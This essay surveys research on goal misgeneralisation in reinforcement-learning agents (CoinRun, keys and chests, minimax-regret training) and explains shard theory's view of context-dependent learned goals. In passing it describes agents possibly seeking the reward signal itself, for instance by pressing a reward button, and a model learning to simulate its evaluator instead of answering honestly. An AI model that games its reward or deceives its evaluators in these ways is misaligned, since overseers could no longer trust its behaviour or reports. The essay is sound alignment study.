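# Goal misgeneralisation and conflicting sub-goals in trained agents: shard theory and the evidence for it

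## How reward shapes a policy, and what it means for a policy to have a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The method has been used to build game players and robot controllers, and is now used to shape large language models. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a program trained this way meets a setting unlike those of its training and stays skilful, but uses its skill for something other than what its designers rewarded. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, holds that such training builds many learned influences on a program's decisions rather than copying a single goal from the reward.

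### The training loop

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action, such as moving left. The environment changes, and the training code records a number for that step, called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one trip through a maze. The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that earlier rewards count for more.

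The same loop applies to language models. The observation is the text so far, the actions are the next pieces of text, and the reward comes from a grader, which may be a person, a program that runs tests on code, or a second model trained to imitate human ratings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its analysis on a network that first learns to predict large amounts of text and is then adjusted by reinforcement learning. A language model therefore starts reinforcement learning with a good deal of knowledge, some of it about how developers train language models, whereas a maze agent usually starts with random weights.

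The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions. It is a function that takes in an observation and gives a probability to each available action. In modern work it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Reward is a number that the training code computes from what happened. Textbooks often describe the agent as aiming to maximise reward, which is accurate as a description of the problem that engineers set for the training algorithm. Whether the trained network aims at reward, or at anything, is a separate, empirical question.

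### The policy gradient

The argument over goals mostly concerns agents trained by policy gradient methods. The oldest of these that is still in common use, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Its update rule, as given in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), is in slightly lighter notation:

θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ stands for all the weights, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to aₜ, the action it took in situation sₜ at step t. ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make that action more likely next time. Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and α is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. The algorithm runs an episode, works out for each action which change to the weights would have made it more likely, and makes that change in proportion to the reward that followed.

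Suppose a policy has a single weight, θ, and chooses between left and right. It goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. If it goes right and receives a reward of 1, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5. With a learning rate α of 1, θ moves from 0 to 0.5, and the chance of going right next time rises to about 62%. With a reward of 0, θ would have stayed at 0. The reward affects the policy's later choices only by changing θ.

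The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the effect as raising the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering it for those that lead to low returns. If rewards are never negative, the basic formula pushes the probability of every action up to some degree, and poorly rewarded actions become less likely only because others are pushed up more. Programmers therefore tend to subtract a baseline from the return, usually an estimate of the return expected from that situation, so that actions that do worse than expected are pushed down. *Part 3* of OpenAI's online course in reinforcement learning proves that subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

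The derivation in that chapter also shows why reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to the weights then removes the environment's terms, because changing the weights does not change the rules of the maze. The reward function does not depend on the weights either, so it only scales the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities by how much the episode earned, regardless of why it earned it.

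The division of labour is plain in code. Cut down to one line for acting and one for learning, the course's sample program amounts to this:

    action = policy(observation)
    loss = −(log-probability of action × return)

The first line runs whenever the agent acts, during training and afterwards. The second line, the only one that uses reward, runs only during training. If an engineer deletes the second line when training ends, the agent behaves exactly as before. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that, after training, what a learned system does no longer depends directly on the objective used to select it.

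Reward need not be an input to the finished policy, but a policy can still end up pursuing it. Some designers do give the policy reward as an input. PPO, a widely used successor to REINFORCE, trains a critic alongside the policy to predict returns, and the two often share weights. A policy that observes a score display, or has been given text about graders, could also learn to represent reward and act on that representation.

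### Why training leaves the goal open

Suppose a designer rewards an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and in every training maze the door is red and at the far right. (Hubinger and colleagues use the red door; the position is added here.) In these mazes, a policy that heads for doors, one that heads for red things, and one that heads for the far right all earn full reward.

More training on the same mazes will not help the designer. If the designer replaced the rule "1 for reaching a door" with "1 for reaching something red", every training episode would receive the same score and lead to the same updates. With the same random seed, training would produce a network with identical weights. The two rules differ in what the designer intends and in how they score situations that never came up in training.

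Those situations matter because agents are rarely used only under the conditions they trained in. A distribution is the range of situations an agent meets and how often it meets each one. A distribution shift is a change in that distribution between training and use. An agent is out of distribution when it faces kinds of situations that training did not include. If the maze agent faces a blue door on the left and a red ball in the middle, the three policies no longer behave alike.

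An agent can fail out of distribution by losing its competence, for instance by walking into walls. It can also navigate the maze competently but go to the ball instead of the intended target. This second failure is goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) regard it as potentially more dangerous, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. In their best-known case, a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin runs past it to the end of the level.

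If reward does not determine which of the candidates an agent learns, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the leanings that come from the network's architecture and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy goal, meaning something that went together with reward in training, when the proxy rests on simpler features than the intended goal or when the agent meets it more often. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that position gave no clue, and then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent had to favour either colour or shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out the occasions when the red line blocked the way to the gem, although nothing in the reward had ranked colour above shape. It is not clear that the agent made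 a mistake, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

### Two senses of "goal"

So far "goal" has meant whatever best describes where the agent goes. This behavioural sense has a precedent in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe aims to a system when doing so helps to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese on its left or its right. For the candidate goal of getting the cheese, the paper constructs a family of model mice that covers every possible success rate, each behaving as randomly as its success rate allows. The mouse's score is how much better the best of these models predicts its behaviour than a coin toss does. A mouse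 that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how far the success rate is from chance in either direction.

In the red-door agent's training mazes, the measure would give the same score for doors, red things and the right-hand end, since all three pick out the same outcomes. Testing the agent in altered mazes separates these three, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that every goal splits into finer ones. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether cream cheese would do, and whether the mouse would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an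 objective quantity, only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system. That conclusion seems stronger than the examples require, because an experimenter who moves the door and repaints it has learned something definite about the agent, even if further variations remain untried.

Behaviour is limited evidence of an agent's goals in other ways too. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent may miss a target because it lacks the skill to reach it, even if it has that goal, and that a system with a different goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, navigate small grids to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in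 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. This could be a weak second goal or a habit carried over from text in which keys matter, and the counts alone don't show which.

In the internal sense, a policy has a goal if something inside the network represents an outcome and drives the choice of actions towards it. Definitions differ in how much they require of the network. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" only when a network searches through options and ranks them by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't meet their standard, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching through options. Ngo and colleagues require the policy to consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it leads to favoured outcomes, though the prediction can be implicit in the weights. A looser definition, which is the most useful for small networks, would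 count a group of activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input) that represents where the door is and drives movement towards it, whether or not the network predicts anything.

Showing that a policy has a goal in this sense takes two steps. Researchers first train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations. Arghal and colleagues recovered a coarse map of the grid from their language model this way, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. But a network can contain information that it never uses, so researchers then overwrite the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

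Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game. Simple probes on its activations predicted whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction, far better than the same kind of probe on the raw board. When the researchers wrote a different plan into those activations, they could steer the agent into carrying it out. This is good evidence that a network trained only on reward can hold representations of future outcomes that control what it does. Since the rewarded outcome in Sokoban is always boxes on targets, the study doesn't show which of several equally rewarded goals an agent will plan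 towards.

### Four hypotheses about what training produces

If the red-door agent's new maze had a button that directly raised the recorded reward, four hypotheses about what the agent learned in training would predict different behaviour.

- The agent pursues reward itself. If it can work out what the button does, it goes for the button and leaves the door alone.
- The agent pursues the intended goal. It goes to the door, whatever the door's colour or position.
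- The agent pursues a single proxy goal. It goes to red things, say, and does so wherever it finds itself.
- The agent has several goals, each active in some contexts and weak or silent in others. It may make for red things when one is close by and drift to the right when none is, and when two goals are active at once they can pull it in different directions.

Shard theory falls under the last of these, though one can hold that view without accepting the rest of the theory. Ngo and colleagues allow for it when they compare a policy that has learned several goals to a person with conflicting drives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training could leave in advanced AI, likewise includes "kludges", patchworks of motives that together produce behaviour as well suited to training as any single motive could.

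It is harder to tell whether an agent has one goal or several than to tell whether it is pursuing doors or red things. Any fixed pattern of behaviour, however patchy, maximises some objective if the objective is complicated enough. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Judged on behaviour alone, the claim that an agent has several goals can only mean that a few simple goals with conditions attached predict its behaviour better than one simple goal does. The claim is more exact when it is about the agent's internals. The network should then contain separate parts that push towards different outcomes, and an experimenter should be able to weaken one without disabling the others.

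## Game-playing agents that kept their skill and pursued the wrong goal

The first experiments designed to produce goal misgeneralisation appeared in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps of PPO. The number of levels matters because an agent that trains on only a few tends to memorise sequences of moves, and then fails in a new level because it lacks the skill to play it. The 2022 version of the paper, with Lauro Langosco as first author, replaced the original term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralisation".

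### The coin and the keys

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, jumps over obstacles and dodges monsters, and earns a reward only when it touches a coin. In the standard game the coin always sits at the far right. After training an agent on that version, researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

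The agent did pick up some coins, but two later studies suggest this was accidental. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the resulting agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude script that only moved or jumped to the right. The small gap may just mean that the trained agent is better at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible to their own CoinRun agent and found that its score hardly changed. An agent can therefore have a success rate near 60% without steering towards the coin.

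Koch and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. In testing, they counted runs in which the agent skipped the coin but reached the end separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. The more often the coin was placed at random in training, the less often the agent skipped it. The agent trained at 2% skipped it about a third as often as the agent trained at 0%, but died or got stuck more often.

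In the keys-and-chests experiment, the wrong goal matched the reward less closely during training than in CoinRun, where the match was perfect. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys and uses up one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key and opened chests along the way did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it had already collected.

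Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it encountered them more often than reward. Their evidence, a fall in reward and a description of the agent's behaviour, is weaker than the counts for CoinRun. They also describe a mixed goal, in which the agent collects as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

### A formal definition

The 2022 version of the paper gives a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill, using a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues had developed. It compares two explanations of a recorded path through an environment, written τ. Under one, the path came from an "agent", which has a goal from some list and heads for it, apart from a share ε of random moves. Under the other, it came from a "device", which reacts to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed table and has no goal. In slightly simplified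 notation:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R w(R) · ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

R is a candidate goal, w(R) is its weight before anyone sees the path, and the integral averages over every possible share of random moves. The second line treats the two explanations as equally likely at the start. A policy misgeneralises its goal if, in the new environment, it earns low reward but the agent explanation is more likely than the device explanation.

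Suppose a path runs ten steps straight to the right across an open grid of 400 squares. For simplicity, the rival explanation here is a walker that moves at random in four directions, rather than a device with a table. The random walker would take this path about once in a million tries. A walker heading for the square where the path ends would take it about 12% of the time, averaged over all values of ε. Because the goal could have been any square, we divide this by 400, which gives about 1 in 3,300. Even after this correction, the path is around 300 times more likely under the goal explanation.

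Koch and colleagues tested the method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from an agent. The probability was only 0.0674 for paths imitating a policy that had memorised a single route and wandered at random until it reached that route. The formula separates the two failures as intended, but the researchers had written the paths to illustrate them. They concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments, and that it is hard to choose a sensible list of goals in advance.

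*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out another gap in the definition, which makes goal-directedness precise but leaves "low reward" undefined. This matters in CoinRun, where a script that runs blindly to the right gets 55%, so 59% is a weaker result than it looks.

### Too many goals fit

A more serious difficulty is that almost any behaviour maximises some reward, as in the case of the bottle cap. Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent behaves like a maximiser of some reward R′ in both training and testing, while a maximiser of the true reward would behave the same way in training but differently in testing. Taken literally, this definition includes an agent that performs well in training but walks into a corner and stays there in testing, even though it has plainly lost its skill.

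The same problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a strong version of it for agents whose objective includes a bonus for acting randomly. For any policy such an agent has, and any long-run values assigned to the situations it can be in, some reward function makes that policy optimal and yields exactly those values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data.

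Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Pairs such as a reward for doors and a reward for red things do cause trouble. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation "goal-environment ambiguity". In the paper's main example, an evaluator scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

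The definition is useful only if it limits which goals count. Koch and colleagues exclude any "goal" that just restates the policy, and in their grid the allowed goals are squares to reach. A high score shows that at least one allowed goal fits the agent's behaviour, but not which one. Ten steps to the right, for example, fit the goal of reaching any square further along the row.

New tests can rule out some of the candidate goals. In CoinRun, "reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" predict the same behaviour as long as a solid wall closes off the level. For the 2022 version, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going, so "keep moving right" described the policy better. The critic, which predicts returns, gave its highest values just before the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence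 of the coin made no discernible difference to those values. The same round of training had produced a critic that favoured the wall and a policy that favoured moving right, although the reward was for the coin. This isn't a case of two goals competing for control, because the critic doesn't choose the actions.

### Shah and colleagues widen the idea

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a definition of goal misgeneralisation that applies to any learning system. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if one can view the model as performing well at it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and the definition doesn't require the model to represent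 any of them.

The capability condition adds to the 2022 CoinRun paper's definition. A model counts as capable of a task only if, with a little tuning, it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this provisional, and it depends heavily on what counts as "quickly". Rajcic and Søgaard describe an alternative in which researchers first measure what an agent can do in controlled settings and then ask how much of that ability it uses for the goal in question.

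In one DeepMind example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and during training it often had an expert partner that knew the order. In testing, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, doing far worse than a policy acting at random, even though it could observe its past rewards. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. The agent got no reward for following its partner, but a separate part of its training pushed the network to predict where the partner was, which complicates the example.

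Another agent collected apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes the monsters often ran out, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its behaviour fell between the intended policy and one that always prefers shields, which Shah and colleagues describe as a point on a spectrum of goals.

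Two of their examples use no reinforcement learning. In one, they gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample conversations in which it had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the values of exactly two unknowns. The model handled one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it still asked a question first: "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least once before answering, even though the prompt told it to give the value when it knew all the variables.

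The other is a toy flight-booking assistant that learns by searching for preferences that explain a customer's past choices. Each flight has a cost, a number of stops, and a 1 if it flies at night. The customer's true weights on these are −1, −5 and −3: she dislikes all three, stops most of all. She has twice chosen a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices equally well, because the dislike of stops decides them. Now offer two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 5 and one by night at a cost of 8. By her real weights they score −5 and −11, so she wants the first. By the learned weights they score 5 and 10, and the assistant books the second. (The last pair of flights is an added illustration.)

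These cases show that the problem doesn't depend on rewards or neural networks. They also stretch the idea of a goal. Shah and colleagues are willing to say that an image classifier has the goal of detecting snow if it labels any animal on snow a wolf, but it is hard to see what "goal" adds here to the older notion of a misleading correlation. The word seems more useful for a system that takes a series of steps and adjusts them to reach an outcome.

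They are more cautious about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had rewarded helpful answers only to innocent questions, this would be goal misgeneralisation. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice. The fault would then lie in the feedback, and the behaviour would be specification gaming, which means scoring well on a badly chosen reward. An agent that misgeneralises its goal scores badly even though the reward may be correct.

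### Remedies

Making an agent more competent won't necessarily help. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans using a learned model of the world. A more accurate model makes the agent less likely to blunder, but if it has the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more effectively.

More varied training can prevent goal misgeneralisation when designers know what to vary. In the DeepMind replication of CoinRun, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. The apple-collecting agent behaved as intended after training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters. But Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can list beforehand every feature of a real environment that stays fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

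Armstrong and colleagues tried having the agent learn more than one possible reward. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward information. A proprietary algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand side. An overseer could choose between them by looking at a typical image for each. When the coin reward was chosen, the agent trained on that estimated reward for another 100,000 steps and then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two rewards without a human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

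Both beat the ordinary agent's 59.13%, but the word "solving" in the paper's subtitle seems too strong. The paper gives no score for an agent trained directly on levels with a moving coin, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining 28% is due to lack of skill. The result does support the idea that the original agent could already do the intended task, since the extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps.

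A language model can also supply the missing preference. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo recorded runs of an agent whose cheese had always been in or near one corner of a maze. In 80% of queries, it recognised that the cheese and its location could not be told apart as goals. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, asked GPT-4 to compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its answers. Further training with this reward model improved results for seven sizes of the region in which the cheese had originally appeared, but not when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place, so that the two goals had coincided completely.

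Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an unchanged CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. This raised its score, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was unsure which action to take, and about as well as asking when the scene looked unusual.

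To find out why, the researchers trained two more programs to decide when to call the expert, this time with access to the test levels. The first was given the screen, and it called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second was given only the agent's internal summary of the screen. It called the expert less often with the coin visible (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), apparently relying on ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, it is slightly misleading to say that the agent ignores the coin, because it may not detect the coin at all.

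### Training on the levels with the greatest regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that rare levels have little effect on an agent's average score. If 99 of every 100 training levels have the coin at the end and one has it off to the side, an agent that always runs right averages 0.99 out of a possible 1. Learning to go to the coin could raise that average by only 0.01.

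Regret is the best return any policy could get in a level minus the return this policy gets. It picks out the level that matters:

| Level | Best possible return | Return from always running right | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin off to the side | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin sealed behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. For the agent in the table, the adversary would choose levels with the coin off to the side until running right no longer earned a high return. If it chose the levels with the lowest return instead, it would waste training on levels that nobody can solve, as the third row shows.

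Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this. One assumes that ordinary training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. It concerns "distinguishing" levels, where some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does quite badly on the right one. If these levels make up no more than a share ε of training, at least one of the policies that training could accept pursues the wrong goal in full. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is, because it leaves out inductive bias.

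The second theorem covers a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. When the agent can see the whole level, the lowest achievable value is zero, so the policy's regret is at most ε in every level. Its average return is therefore within ε of the best possible on any mixture of those levels it meets later. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, because some regret is unavoidable.

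Their experiments used three small grid worlds: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and a version of keys and chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With ordinary training, the corner and keys agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total. The dish agents needed about 1%. These results suggest that the 2% from CoinRun is specific to that game. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The best of them altered existing levels to make new ones and used the true best return for each. It succeeded in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

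That method uses the best possible return in each level, which is rarely known in real training. In keys and chests, computing it meant checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting things. Without it, the adversary has to use the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level, and if the agent has never done well there, there seems to be little room for improvement. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse in keys and chests than ordinary training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found another weakness. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible, and learning stalls even if the agent could still improve in other levels.

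The approach also assumes that the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. With no such levels in training, the editing method worked only when its edits could create them. So with minimax regret, designers don't have to know which levels matter, but they still have to build a space of levels that includes them.

### One wrong goal or several

All of these tests record what an agent did when two goals called for different behaviour. They are good evidence that the agent competently pursued the wrong goal, but much weaker evidence about what inside it caused this. The keys-and-chests agent could have a single goal that gives some value to keys and some to chests, which is roughly how Abdel Sadek and colleagues model it. It could equally have two goals, one that takes over when a key is near and another when a chest is. Both would send it on detours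 for keys it can't use. The same two explanations are possible for the apple-collecting agent, whose behaviour was halfway between two policies.

Results from the corner maze hint that agents don't always adopt just one goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different square each time. As the training improved, the agents succeeded with the cheese in more of the squares, rather than switching from the corner to the cheese all at once. An intermediate agent might be under two influences whose strength depends on where the cheese is, have one odd goal, or be unable to recognise the cheese in some places. The CoinRun agent may be a simpler case. If Trinh and colleagues are right that it doesn't represent the coin, its pull to the right can't be overriding a weaker desire for the coin.

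Moving the coin or the cheese again won't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers have since tried to tell them apart by altering activations inside a cheese-seeking maze network and by controlling how agents acquire their goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach, using maze agents trained on one goal and then another.

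## What shard theory proposes

Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues set out their account of context-dependent influences in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that began in July 2022. Pope was then a doctoral student in machine learning, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Their central essay is about people. It makes three assumptions about the brain, then gives an openly speculative account of how a baby comes to seek juice. The claim about artificial agents grew out of the same reasoning, but one can accept that claim and still doubt much of the neuroscience.

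### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. The cortex, the outer layer that does much of our perceiving and deciding, would then start out rather like a neural network with random weights. Genes lay out its regions and the main connections between them, but don't supply a circuit for recognising dogs or wanting sweets. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope allowed some exceptions: genes do wire up the circuits that keep the heart beating, and probably those that pull a hand back from something painful and draw a baby's eyes to faces.

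Their second assumption is that the brain learns by predicting what the eyes, ears and body will register next, and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. Engineers call this self-supervised learning, and language models learn to predict text through a version of it. This kind of learning produces a world model, a learned representation of what is around and what is likely to happen.

The last assumption is that the brain also does reinforcement learning. Simple inborn circuits produce a reward when, for example, sugar touches the tongue, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before. Things that regularly precede a reward become rewarding themselves. A dog trainer who always makes the same sound before giving a treat can eventually reward the dog with the sound alone.

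These assumptions fit together because of a limit on what genes can do. Each brain learns its own concept of juice, in neurons that can't be identified in advance, so it is hard to see how genes could connect "juice" directly to "want". But they can make sugar rewarding and leave the rest to learning. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) suggests that the inborn part could be as crude as a mechanism that strengthens every computation that started in the last 30 seconds.

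### The juice example

Suppose a baby waving its arms near a juice pouch happens to grab it and gets some juice in its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens what it has just been doing, including a link that amounts to "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it". So far this is little more than a reflex. The reward also strengthens some random twitches, but Udell points out that twitches come before bad outcomes about as often as good ones, so they don't build up in the same way.

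Another day, the pouch is behind the baby, whose world model now keeps track of things that are out of sight. If the baby turns round, seeing the pouch triggers the grabbing rule, and the reward strengthens both the turn and the grab. The baby can learn in the same way to crawl towards juice, or to cry until an adult brings it. Each of these rules has its own trigger, and following one rule often triggers the next.

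Meanwhile, the baby has learned through predictive learning what its movements tend to do. It can therefore learn a more general rule, which is to make movements that its world model predicts will lead to juice. Similar rules work for toys and for company. Pope and Turner suggest that a simple planner develops this way, letting the baby compare courses of action before it moves.

In shard theory, a shard is the set of context-dependent computations that result from similar past rewards. A baby's juice-shard is everything in its brain that was built up by past rewards from juice and now steers it towards juice. A subshard is one piece of this, such as the rule for grabbing a pouch in plain view. The context that activates a shard can be something the baby sees, a memory or a state of mind, and a shard is most active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it. CHAI's *The Shard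 Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from Turner's research centre, gives a social example. A friend's smile rewards whatever led to it, perhaps a joke or the decision to meet up, and the resulting "friendship-shard" makes a person more likely to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

A shard doesn't have to plan or represent an outcome, and many shards would be no more than bundles of triggered habits. This makes "shard" a broader term than "goal" in the internal sense. An agent whose behaviour changes with the context may have shards in Pope and Turner's sense without having several goals.

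The juice-shard steers towards juice rather than the reward signal because the reward strengthened computations related to juice. The next section covers the general argument Turner makes from this point.

### Bidding and conflict

A baby will have other shards besides the one for juice, and they can push the planner towards different plans. Pope and Turner use "bidding" as a metaphor for this influence. When the juice-shard is active, it affects the planner in ways that have made plans leading to juice more likely in the past. The shard doesn't have to work out which bid would succeed. If thinking of a pouch has often led to a plan for getting one, reward will have strengthened the tendency to think of pouches. Pope and Turner don't give a rule for how strong each bid is or how the planner combines them.

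Shard theory's proponents expect training to remove what they call micro-incoherence. An example is a baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult, and so reaches neither. Going to either one would bring some reward, so reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen sticking with a choice.

The same pressure doesn't determine how much juice is worth relative to company. A baby that goes for the juice when the pouch is close and for the adult when the adult smiles can do well in both situations, so both shards keep receiving reward and neither has to give way every time. Conflict between them can therefore last, as long as it doesn't lead to dithering that reduces reward.

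Pope thinks we can see this in adults. Filan's example is people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. In Pope's account, one set of shards is active when someone thinks about the coming week and another when Oreos are in view. The first set leads the person to arrange things so that the second is rarely active. Someone with fixed values for Oreos and fitness would just weigh them up and have no reason to keep Oreos out of the house. The example is suggestive, but I don't think it rules out a single set of values, because a person who wanted only to be fit and knew they were prone to lapses might do the same.

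A separate question is whether shards would eventually merge. Udell thinks shards able to bargain perfectly would together behave almost like one utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a single score. A contributor to the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory* expects a more goal-directed shard, or a group of such shards, to end up in control.

### The claim about artificial agents

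Udell applies the theory to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in general. If a network can represent a proxy for reward, and pursuing that proxy earns slightly more reward, he expects the proxy to gain some lasting influence. A trained agent should therefore end up with many proxies. Udell contrasts this with the hypotheses that the agent pursues a single proxy or reward itself.

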